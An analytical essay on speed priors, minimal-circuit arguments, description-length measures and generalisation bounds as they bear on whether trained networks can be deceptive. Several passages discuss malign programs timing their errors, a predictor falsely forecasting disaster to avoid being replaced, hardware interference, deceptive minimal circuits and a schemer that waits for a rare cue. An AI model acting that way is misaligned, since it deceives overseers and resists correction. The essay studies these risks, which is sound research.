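Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes the speed prior as based on the fastest way of describing objects instead of the shortest. In this example, however, the prior still favors the short, slow program by a factor of about a million, because it counts every bit of length twice. The description is more accurate for long sequences, because as a sequence grows, a program's share of the weight approaches zero if its running time grows faster than a competing program's.

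The penalty for slowness is small for a program that simulates a universe. A program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses only about 332 bits. It would still outweigh a fast predictor that is 500 bits longer, although a strict limit on running time would exclude it.

Filan and colleagues proved the first general error bounds for these priors. If a sequence is fully determined and some program prints it in polynomial time, the number of errors under either prior grows at most with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences with some randomness, they have a comparable bound only for their variant. Schmidhuber's speed prior is harder to bound because it penalizes a program's length twice, and a program that reproduces 1,000 coin flips must contain about 1,000 bits of noise. Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound fails for the speed prior.

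Unlike the universal prior, speed priors can be calculated with a known bound on the remaining error. After k phases, the rest of the calculation adds at most 2⁻ᵏ to Schmidhuber's prior. Approximating that prior well takes exponential time in the worst case, and Filan and colleagues' algorithm for their variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither prior has a good polynomial-time approximation, for the same reason Putnam gave about computable predictors in general. If one existed, Putnam's method would give a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time and that the predictor gets wrong at every step, but the error bound allows only logarithmically many errors.

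### A similar bound for neural networks

Bushnaq carries the argument over to neural networks by replacing programs with parameter settings. The learner starts with equal weight on every setting in some finite region and updates by Bayes' rule. Choose any setting w in the region, and call another setting a match if its log-probabilities differ from those of w by at most ε bits on every possible input. After n labels,

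excess loss over w ≤ log₂(volume of the region ÷ volume of the matches) + nε.

The proof is the same as before, except that the volume of matching settings replaces the number of strings that begin with a given program. Suppose one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the region matches w to within 0.001 bits per label. Over 100,000 labels, the learner then loses at most 1,000 + 100,000 × 0.001 = 1,100 bits more than w does. With more data, it is better to choose a smaller tolerance, although fewer settings will then match.

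The bound holds even if the inputs come from different distributions. It would cover a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then tested on photographs taken indoors, provided that some setting in the region does well on both. Results from singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient, usually assume that training and test data come from the same source. Without that assumption, matches must agree on every possible input, not just on average. This may make their volume much smaller, and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate it for real networks.

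It is also unclear how closely equal weight on parameter settings resembles equal weight on programs. Bushnaq expects that a computer with enough time and memory could imitate a network-based learner with a modest number of extra bits. He thinks the reverse is false for networks in general, because he defines them to include any family of functions with adjustable parameters, even polynomials. He tried to prove the reverse for transformers that write out their reasoning, which can simulate a computer with limited memory, but found this harder than he expected.

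Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, follows one path through the parameters and ends at one setting, whereas the bound concerns an average over all settings. The difference can be large. Suppose 1,024 programs of equal length each predict only 0s except for a single 1, which comes at a different moment for each program. The data are 0s until the last of these moments. A learner that uses one program until it fails may pick them in the worst order and make 1,023 mistakes. A learner that takes a majority vote among the programs that have not yet failed makes at most one.

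Gradient descent won't necessarily do that badly. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that it sometimes behaves like a random draw from the settings that fit the data. But those experiments used tables of 128 bits, and they don't prove that the bound holds for a large trained network.

### What a limit on total error allows

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter argued that induction with cut-offs behaves sensibly because of its error bound. Another replied that a predictor should also generalise well and have no goals of its own, and offered perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of how error bounds could guarantee this. The first pointed out that the bound covers all the errors the predictor will ever make, not just their average. The second agreed but said that programs with goals of their own can still choose when to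 make their errors, as they can under the universal prior.

The arithmetic supports the second commenter. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound permits a hundred 10-bit errors, as does the universal prior's guarantee. Over a million predictions, these errors add a thousandth of a bit to the average loss, which a test of average accuracy would barely detect.

A hundred such errors is the worst case, however. At any moment, the remaining excess loss is at most the negative base-2 logarithm of the honest program's current share of the weight. In the earlier comparison where the agents had a lead of 100 bits, this bound allows about ten such errors, because each one makes the honest program about a thousand times heavier relative to the programs that predicted wrongly. If the honest program already has half the weight, the bound allows less than one such error. So the danger depends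 on how far ahead the malign programs are, and the honest program's length only limits how large that lead can be.

The second commenter also pointed out that the bound doesn't cover predictions that no data will ever test. Suppose engineers ask the predictor what would happen if they replaced it, and it falsely forecasts a disaster. If they believe the forecast and leave the predictor in place, they never observe the outcome, so the predictor is never penalized for the false forecast. The proof also assumes that programs can only output predictions, but a program on real hardware might be able to interfere with the machine.

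*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a paper on imitation learning, suggests catching well-timed errors by having the system ask a human for help whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities. A lie would then trigger a request for help as long as an honest model still counts as plausible. If the honest model is 100 bits behind, models with a very small share of the weight must count as plausible too, and the system may have to ask often.

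The two commenters also disagreed about what kind of program would win. Simulating our universe faithfully takes far more computation than any practical time limit allows, so the limit usually excludes the true laws of physics along with the agents. The second commenter concluded that the winning programs need not resemble scientific theories, which would make it hard to know how they will behave in new situations. The first answered that scientists also rarely simulate anything from first principles, and mostly look for faster approximations. That is true, but scientists choose between theories by judging the theories themselves, without counting the length of every approximation used to apply them, while the predictor has to judge the approximations.

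One kind of winner would be a program that learns. If predicting some part of the world takes a million bits of facts, a program that stores them is at least that long. A general learning method of a few thousand bits could learn the same facts from past data, though it would make errors along the way. But we can infer little from the outer predictor's error bound about how the inner method chooses among its own hypotheses.

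### Whether a smallest circuit can have aims of its own

Christiano blamed the universal prior's problems on "too much compute" and wondered whether selecting purely for efficiency would avoid them. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a task can be a daemon, his term for something that pursues its own goals and solves the task only because that serves them. He didn't think the answer mattered much in itself, since realistic training methods also favour simplicity, but he expected finding it to produce useful concepts.

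His intuition was that it can't. A daemon has to work out whether to cooperate, and if the answer is always yes, that reasoning is wasted. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 gates, and 300 of them decide whether to cooperate. If those 300 output "yes" on every input in the problem, replacing them with a fixed "yes" gives a 9,700-gate circuit that solves the problem equally well. The smaller circuit can no longer turn against its user on other inputs.

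The gates may not be so easy to separate. Christiano notes that someone could scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller circuit for the same problem. A proof that a smaller circuit always exists therefore could not rely on an efficient way to construct one. Daemons are also hard to define. The smallest circuit that predicts a chess player's moves may have to plan as the player does, in which case the problem itself requires a circuit that pursues a goal.

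Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His construction has two assumptions:

- For some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

He then merges the collection into one large task, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The circuit's actions cannot change which task is drawn, so doing well on the merged task means doing well on average across the collection, and the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit runs a deceptive policy on at least one input. The saving Christiano had in mind applies to the circuit as a whole, but minimising the circuit does not require the policies it finds to be minimal. The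 smallest circuit will use whichever search takes the least computation, and that search may favour simple policies. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* repeats this argument against the hope that a penalty on computation would eliminate the extra thinking that deception requires.

The merging step is sound, but it establishes little, and the argument still depends on whether the two assumptions are plausible. One commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception and would apply to any other trait. The proof also doesn't use the claim that the circuit searches. It shows that if a smallest circuit for a collection of tasks can be deceptive, so can a smallest circuit for a single task, and the converse is trivial.

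Another commenter doubted the first. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit could contain one. Hubinger answered that a circuit can't store solutions to enough different tasks. If a learning method takes a million gates and a ready-made solution takes 2,000, storing solutions takes fewer gates only for fewer than 500 tasks. He would be surprised if some step-by-step search were not the best way to find the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would eventually lose, but expected good shortcuts to beat general learning.

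The case of circuits partly supports the commenter's view. A circuit has no loops, so every step of a search needs its own gates. Testing 1,000 candidate policies at 500 gates each takes 500,000 gates, whereas a short program could do it with one loop. A smallest circuit therefore includes learning only if the learning saves many gates elsewhere. Hubinger's construction makes a deceptive smallest circuit conceivable, but nobody has exhibited a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

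Certifying that a circuit is minimal is a separate problem from showing that it is safe. If Hubinger is right, a circuit could be proven minimal and still be deceptive. If Christiano's intuition is right, the theorem would cover only exactly minimal circuits, and people would need evidence that no smaller circuit would do the same job before they could apply it. Complexity theorists know no general method of finding such evidence that is much better than brute force, so an engineer would at best have a nearly minimal circuit. If 1 per cent of the gates in a million-gate circuit were spare, that would be 10,000 gates, which might be plenty for a daemon. A useful theorem would have to prove a limit on what a given number of spare gates can do.

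### Residual networks and nearly minimal circuits

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, approximately minimises the size of a circuit. These networks compute with real numbers, so Jacot asks how many gates a circuit needs to approximate a function to within an error ε. If halving the error multiplies the number of gates by more than four, the function belongs to what he calls the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime. He infers from published measurements of how language models improve with data that these models are far inside this regime.

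In this regime, Jacot proves that the average of even a thousand functions is, on his measure, at most a constant factor more complex than the individual functions are on average. The proof combines many crude circuits with a few accurate ones, chosen at random. The set of functions with at most a given complexity is therefore convex, up to that constant. This matters because convex problems have no false minima where a search can get stuck.

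Jacot then defines a complexity R for the network's parameters. It adds up their sizes and gives more weight to those that affect the output strongly. The main theorem connects R with circuit size in both directions:

- One can prune a network of complexity R down to a circuit of about R²/ε² gates while changing its output by at most about ε.
- If a function varies smoothly enough, one can turn a family of circuits that approximates it ever more closely into networks for which R/ε grows at about the same rate as the number of gates.

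Converting a circuit to a network and back can therefore square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees a circuit with at most about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The abstract's phrase "within a power of 2 of being optimal" refers to this squaring, not to a factor of two. Jacot suspects that the increase is usually smaller, and shows that it is for functions built from smooth steps.

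Jacot has not proved that training minimises R. The theorem compares the best networks with the best circuits, and gradient descent may not find the best network. R is hard to optimise because it depends on the largest effect that any change inside the network could have on the output. A simpler version is easier to work with, but Jacot has not proved the theorem for it. He calls the result a first step and reports promising preliminary work on gradient descent. He expects the main difficulty there to be showing that training escapes saddle points, where the slope is zero but a lower point exists nearby.

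Pruning a trained network would yield an explicit circuit, which certifies an upper bound on the size needed to approximate the network's function. The theorem's other direction could in principle supply lower bounds, since a function has no small circuits if only networks with a large R can approximate it. But proving this requires ruling out every other parameter setting, and a training run can stop improving without having done so. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified and describes only how size grows as the error shrinks, so it can't be used to calculate the number of gates for a particular network. Even if training minimised R perfectly, the resulting circuit could have a million gates where 1,000 would do, and the argument that a minimal circuit has no room for a daemon wouldn't apply to a circuit with that many spare gates.

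## Description lengths and complexity measures that can be computed

Researchers estimate the complexity of a real network with a surrogate, a computable quantity that replaces Kolmogorov complexity. A surrogate can be a dependable upper bound, since if a file and an unpacking program together reproduce a network, the function the network computes has a complexity of at most their combined length. A surrogate can be a dependable lower bound only if it stays below some fixed number, because an unbounded computable lower bound would make the search in the Berry argument possible.

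The main surrogates for trained networks compare as follows, leaving out the fixed length of the unpacking programs:

| Surrogate | What one computes | Relation to Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | The size of a file with rounded or pruned weights | Upper bound for the compressed network |
| Prequential code | The network's total surprise at each new example during training | Upper bound for the data and the trained network together |
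| Prequential code minus final loss | The same total, minus the trained network's surprise at the same data | Neither |
| Requential code | The bits needed to steer a network's training on examples it generated itself | Upper bound for that network |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks | Neither |
| Estimated epiplexity | The model's share of the shortest description found within a time limit | Neither |

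The Lempel-Ziv estimate used in the experiments on simplicity bias is also an upper bound, but computing it requires the full table of a function's outputs, which nobody can write out for a language model.

### A code that learns as it goes

Minimum description length scores a model by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to describe the data using the model. This requires choosing a code for the model, and the obvious one lists the weights. At 4 bits each, 100 million weights take 400 million bits, however little the network has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples, because one could rebuild it from those examples, the training program and the random seed.

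In the prequential code, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. If the model gives the first example a probability p, the sender can encode that example in about −log₂ p bits. Both models then train on it in the same way, so they stay identical, and the sender moves on to the next example. The total length is the sum of −log₂ p over all examples, with each p taken just before the models train on that example.

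Suppose the data are eight coin flips, HHHTHHHH, and the model estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2).

| Flip | H | H | H | T | H | H | H | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave it | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| Bits | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 for copying out the flips. The receiver ends up with both the flips and the trained model, which now gives heads a probability of 0.8. So 6.17 bits plus the length of the learning rule is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the flips and the model together.

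This can be a very loose bound on the model alone, because the code has to reproduce all the noise in the data. If a language model needs an average of 5 bits for each of 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the code takes 10 billion bits. A network of 100 million parameters takes only 3.2 billion bits, even at 32 bits per parameter.

Many researchers therefore subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same data. In the example, the final model needs 0.32 bits for each of the seven heads and 2.32 for the tail, or 4.58 in total, which leaves about 1.6 bits for the model. This remainder is not the length of any code, because eight flips can lead to nine different final models, one for each possible number of heads, and the subtraction gives every one of them less than 2 bits. There are only four strings of two bits, so no code can give nine models descriptions that short.

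Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* why subtracting the final model's loss doesn't generally give an upper bound on the model's complexity. That complexity is roughly the complexity of the data and model together, minus the complexity of the data given the model. An upper bound on the difference requires a lower bound on the subtracted term, but the loss is an upper bound on that term. If the data contain a pattern that the model has missed, subtracting the loss removes too much. Chaitin's theorem restricts the kind of lower-bound claim needed here. In an earlier paper, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write the difference as an upper bound on the network's complexity, but concede that the subtracted term isn't strictly a lower bound.

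### Paying only for what the model doesn't expect

Qiu and colleagues found a valid code that avoids paying for the noise. It describes a network called the student, which trains on examples that it generates itself. A second network, the teacher, usually trains on real data. Each step goes as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a random seed that the receiver also has.
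2. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select a candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batches distributed like the teacher's own output.
3. The sender transmits the number of the selected candidate.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. The number of bits sent at each step is about the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher and the student, which measures how far their predictions differ. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 60 per cent. Sending a specific sequence of 1,000 flips would take close to 1,000 bits. The divergence is 0.029 bits per flip, so sending some batch of 1,000 flips that is typical of the teacher takes about 29 bits. With the overhead in Qiu and colleagues' bound, the average is at most about 44 bits.

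They tested this on networks of 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude below that of the prequential code, and the whole student took less than 4 bits per parameter. Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. In one comparison, the code shrank even though the parameter count grew by two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a network has learned. Part of the saving comes from extra computation, since larger networks take more computation to unpack.

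Qiu and colleagues calculated these lengths without producing the messages. With the fastest method they describe, the number of candidates to search when selecting a batch doubles with each bit of divergence. That is about half a billion candidates for the 1,000 coin flips, and far more for a large batch of text. They instead drew examples directly from the teacher and added up the lengths the messages would have had, and they show that actual lengths would stay very close to this total. They have therefore shown by calculation that a short file exists, but nobody has produced it. Splitting batches into small blocks would make it feasible to write one, but the code would be longer.

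The code describes the student, so it gives no bound for the teacher or for any other network already trained in the ordinary way. The code also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets something it learned earlier.

### Why a loose upper bound is enough for generalisation

The best-established use of these lengths is to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In their survey of learning and compression, Goldberg and colleagues call this the Occam principle. The principle, which has a short proof, is that a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels is unlikely to generalise poorly.

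Take a model that someone fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A trained model depends on the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training could have produced. To arrange this, fix a code for models in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and choose a total probability of failure, δ. Allow a model with an L-bit codeword to fail with probability 2^(−L) × δ. These allowances add up to at most δ over all models. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the allowance and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

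true error − training error ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a model of 100,000 bits, 10 million examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69,315 + 3 and the denominator is 20 million, so the gap is at most about 0.059. If the model gets 2 per cent of its training examples wrong, it gets at most about 7.9 per cent of new ones wrong.

The proof does not require the 100,000-bit description to be the shortest. Suppose the same model also has a 40,000-bit description that nobody has found. With a suitable code, that description would have given a bound of 0.037, so not finding it makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Proving that a description is the shortest would only show that this formula and this code can't give a better guarantee.

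The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, one could train a network, design a language in which that network has a one-bit program, and "prove" that it hardly overfits. One can still choose among 1,024 codes fixed in advance after seeing the data, provided one adds 10 bits to the description length to identify the chosen code. For a description of 100,000 bits, this makes no practical difference.

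For a long time, such bounds came out above 100 per cent. The digit-reading network described earlier takes 1.6 million bits, and with 60,000 training images the formula allows a gap of about 3, which is no limit at all since an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the first useful bounds for neural networks to Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy's 2017 work on a small network with random weights. Others then used ordinary compression methods to get useful bounds for image classifiers trained on more than a million pictures. According to the same paper, these bounds cover the compressed model and may not hold for the original one.

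### Bounds for language models

The formula requires independent examples, but the words of a text depend on each other. Finzi and colleagues (2025) note that counting each document as one example would require extreme compression of the model, because language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They instead keep every context in the training text fixed and bound the average loss on newly drawn next tokens.

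They work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio close to the best use of a given amount of computation. The bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training loss is around 2 nats, so the loss on new data is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The guarantee is still loose, because a gap of 1.8 nats would mean that the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about a sixth of the probability it gave in training.

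They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with published training data, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The bound improved as the models grew, though they left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to compress properly. Qiu and colleagues put the lengths from their own code into the same theorem and, for models of up to about a billion parameters, got tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did no damage. The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, and if that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero.

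The same calculation shows that repeating data can weaken the guarantee. Training many times over on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the code grew faster than the loss fell, and the best guarantee came after about one pass.

All these guarantees concern new data from the same source as the training data. Those for language models are narrower, because they cover only contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap between predicting single tokens and producing good text. However short the model's description is, the theorem does not limit the error on requests that rarely or never came up in training. Bushnaq's bound for an averaged learner can cover such departures from the training data, but Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate it for real networks.

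A bound on average error allows rare failures, even if the distribution of the data does not change. If a model makes no training errors, a similar argument gives a sharper bound, (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is about 0.7 per cent for the 100,000-bit model. A model could satisfy this bound and still fail every time a certain cue appears, as long as the cue appears in less than 0.7 per cent of cases. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 70 billion independent examples. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity, or for a situation that never arises in training, can therefore satisfy a very low bound.

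### Volume as a measure of complexity

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. Start from a trained network and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, the volume of this region is approximately

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the coefficient. Three toy losses with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, show how it works:

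| Excess loss | Share of settings within 0.01 | Share within 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 |
| a² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter shrinks the share by a factor of 100 in the first row, 10 in the second and about 3 in the third. b makes no difference in the second and third rows, so nobody has to specify it. If all d weights matter in the ordinary way, as in the first row, λ is d/2. It is lower in networks with redundant weights.

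The coefficient matters for learning because of a quantity called the free energy. Average e^(−nL(w)) over all settings w in a region, where L(w) is the loss per example in nats, and take minus the logarithm. Most of the average comes from settings whose excess loss is no more than about 1/n, and their share of the region is roughly n^(−λ). If L* is the lowest loss in the region, the average is about e^(−nL*) × n^(−λ), so

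free energy ≈ nL* + λ ln n.

A Bayesian learner gives more weight to regions with lower free energy. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 569 for A and 835 for B, so A is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, it is about 50,115 for A and 49,576 for B, so B is more probable. The preference switches at roughly 43,000 examples. Such a learner starts with simpler solutions and moves to more complex ones when there are enough data for their lower loss to outweigh their added complexity.

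Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a result about description length. They prove that there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds that of the ideal code, which requires knowing the true source of the data, by

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

in nats, where m comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions that the network can represent, and make the grid finer as n grows. A distribution gets a short codeword if a large volume of weights comes close to producing it. For λ = 100 and a million examples, the leading term is about 2,000 bits. For a network in which a million weights all mattered, it would be about 10 million bits.

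The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true source exactly. It applies to a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, and it doesn't give the size of the bounded term. It therefore can't give a number of bits for a particular network and dataset, so the coefficient doesn't bound Kolmogorov complexity in either direction.

### What the coefficient depends on

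A more basic objection is that λ depends on the parametrisation as well as the function. For example, the function that always outputs 0 has λ = 1/2 in a model that computes a × x, because the squared error near a = 0 grows like a². In a model that computes a³ × x, the error grows like a⁶ and λ is 1/6, though both models can represent exactly the same functions. For almost any given function, a designer can choose a parametrisation that gives it a low λ, much as one can choose a programming language in which a given string has a short program.

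Singular learning theory can explain why a Bayesian learner prefers functions with a low learning coefficient, but not why those functions predict the real world well. Its theorems would still hold for a network designed so that those functions were useless. Explaining why actual networks generalise requires facts about their architecture and about the world. The theory also describes the limit of unlimited data, whereas language models often train on only about 20 tokens per parameter.

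### How closely it tracked compression

Urdshals and colleagues also compared estimates of the coefficient with how far they could compress Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded the number of levels at that point, which is higher for models that are harder to compress.

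Within each model, the number of levels rose almost in a straight line with the estimated coefficient over much of training. The fits had an R² of about 0.98 or more, meaning that a line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation, but Urdshals and colleagues left some of the saved versions out of the fits. The other compression methods gave weaker results:

- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model.
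- Noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one.
- Removing attention heads produced such irregular loss curves that they made no comparison with the coefficient.

The close fit for rounding is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Any quantity that rose steadily during training might have fitted nearly as well. Comparing models that have different coefficients at the same stage of training would be a stronger test.

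The fits also don't match the formula meant to explain them. The formula comes from an informal argument that compares the volume of a cell in the rounding grid with the volume of the near-optimal region, without checking that the cell fits inside the region. It predicts about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. With λ = 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, that is half a millionth of a bit, but rounding each weight to one of two values takes a whole bit. The formula also makes the number of bits proportional to λ, whereas the fitted straight lines relate λ to the number of levels, which doubles with every bit. The experiments are evidence of an association, but they give little support to this explanation of it.

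The estimates may be part of the problem. Nobody can compute λ directly for a large network. The estimator moves the weights at random near their trained values, with a penalty for moving away, and multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant. If the constant is 30 and the loss rises by 2 on average, the estimate is 60. The method is accurate for deep linear networks, where the correct value is known from theory. For other networks, the conditions that guarantee correct sampling may not hold, and the estimate changes with a temperature setting that shouldn't matter in theory. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates only in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, which they list as a serious problem. They therefore compare only versions of one model under the same settings.

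They add that the theory doesn't yet cover what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is a large omission for arguments about deception, because many of them concern goals that a model acquires in those stages.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short program, yet an observer with limited time will find nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in 2026 as a measure that matches what such an observer sees. For a source of data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can both sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within the limit. Choose the one that minimises

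length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator provably has nearly the largest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

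In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. All the rules have very short programs. Rule 15 was easy to predict and needed only a small model. Rule 30 looked random, and the models learned nothing. Rule 54 was partly predictable, and the models kept learning more structure throughout training. On rule 54, models that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better than ordinary models once they had enough computation. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because those models had found the short rule itself.

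When computation time is limited, the best model of some data can be much longer than the program that generated them. This matters for the simplicity arguments because a trained network also has limited computation time, so it may be unable to use the shortest program for its data.

Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs to measure epiplexity, so they train networks of various sizes, describe them with the prequential or requential code, and keep the shortest total description they find. With the requential code, that total is an upper bound on the best possible total, but the model's share of it isn't a bound on epiplexity. If the best description found has 100 bits of model and 900 bits of data, the true optimum might have 300 and 600, or 50 and 850, so the epiplexity could be higher or lower than 100. Proofs of high epiplexity are scarce. Assuming that one-way functions exist,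 Finzi and colleagues show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, far slower than their estimates grow for real data.

By those estimates, text has more structure than chess games, and chess games have more than images do, where over 99 per cent of the information looks random. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats. Models that saw the final board first and then predicted the moves acquired more structure than models that saw the moves first. After further training on two new tasks, the board-first models were better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, since a model may have learned a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

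### Training for short descriptions

One could train a network to have a short description length instead of only measuring the length afterwards. The result depends on the code, because any particular code will miss some regularities. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for codes that miss none in the long run. They show that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can imitate a universal machine for a limited number of steps and with limited memory. Learned tokens placed before the input encode the program, and a fixed set of weights interprets it.

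If the code uses about one bit for each bit of that program, the shortest total description exceeds the best one that uses any program within the same limits by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. As the limits grow, the guarantee approaches that of the ideal, uncomputable two-part description. Shaw and colleagues also found a version that ordinary training methods can work with, in which weights take few bits to describe if they cluster around a few shared values or don't need to be precise.

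The guarantee applies to the minimum of this objective, which training may not reach. This was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A good solution to this task could be written by hand, and it was used as a starting point for comparison.

| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
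|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The usual loss | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, and a generalisation bound would cover only strings like those in training. On longer strings, the two that started from random weights did little better than guessing. The solution that works everywhere was more than 3,000 times shorter under the objective, but training from random weights didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simpler test. They suggest one cause may be that the shared values collapsed into a single cluster, which makes precise weights take more bits to encode.

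2.8 million bits is a correct upper bound on what a model needs for this task. Its looseness could be measured only by comparing it with the hand-built 870-bit solution, and nobody can build a language model by hand to make the same comparison.

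## What can be proved when minimality cannot

Nobody can say how much shorter a solution to parity might be than the hand-built one of 870 bits, but parity has a provably minimal solution among finite automata, a simpler class of machines. A finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. For parity, two states are enough, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". One state is not enough, because a one-state machine either accepts every string or rejects every string.

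### Minimal automata

Take the strings of 0s and 1s that end in 01. An obvious automaton remembers the last two bits, starting as if it had just read 11:

| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | No |
| 01 | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| 10 | 00 | 01 | No |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | No |

Minimising the automaton starts with two groups, one containing the accepting state and the other containing the remaining three states. The next step is to split any group whose members move to different groups after the same bit. After a 1, states 00 and 10 move to the accepting state but 11 doesn't, so 11 gets its own group. States 00 and 10 behave identically from then on, and merging them leaves three states. The method works for any automaton once its unreachable states have been removed, and in 1971 John Hopcroft found a version that takes about n log n steps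 for n states.

The proof that two states are too few is also short. With only two states, at least two of the strings empty, 0 and 01 would lead to the same state, and the automaton would treat them alike whatever came next. But it must accept 01 and reject the other two, so 01 needs a different state from both. The empty string and 0 also need different states, because adding a 1 to the empty string gives 1, which the automaton must reject, while adding a 1 to 0 gives 01, which it must accept. So every automaton for this language has at least three states.

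Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent this, because every competing automaton stops at the end of its input. For the same reason, we can infer little about Kolmogorov complexity from the result. An automaton that accepts exactly the strings whose length is a multiple of a million needs a million states, but a very short program can accept the same strings.

The method also needs the whole language. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a finite sample is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that it is NP-hard even to find one whose size is within a fixed power of the smallest. The difficulty comes from the strings that the sample leaves unlabelled. Two strings may share a state unless adding the same ending to both gives strings with different labels, and each decision to merge two strings restricts later ones.

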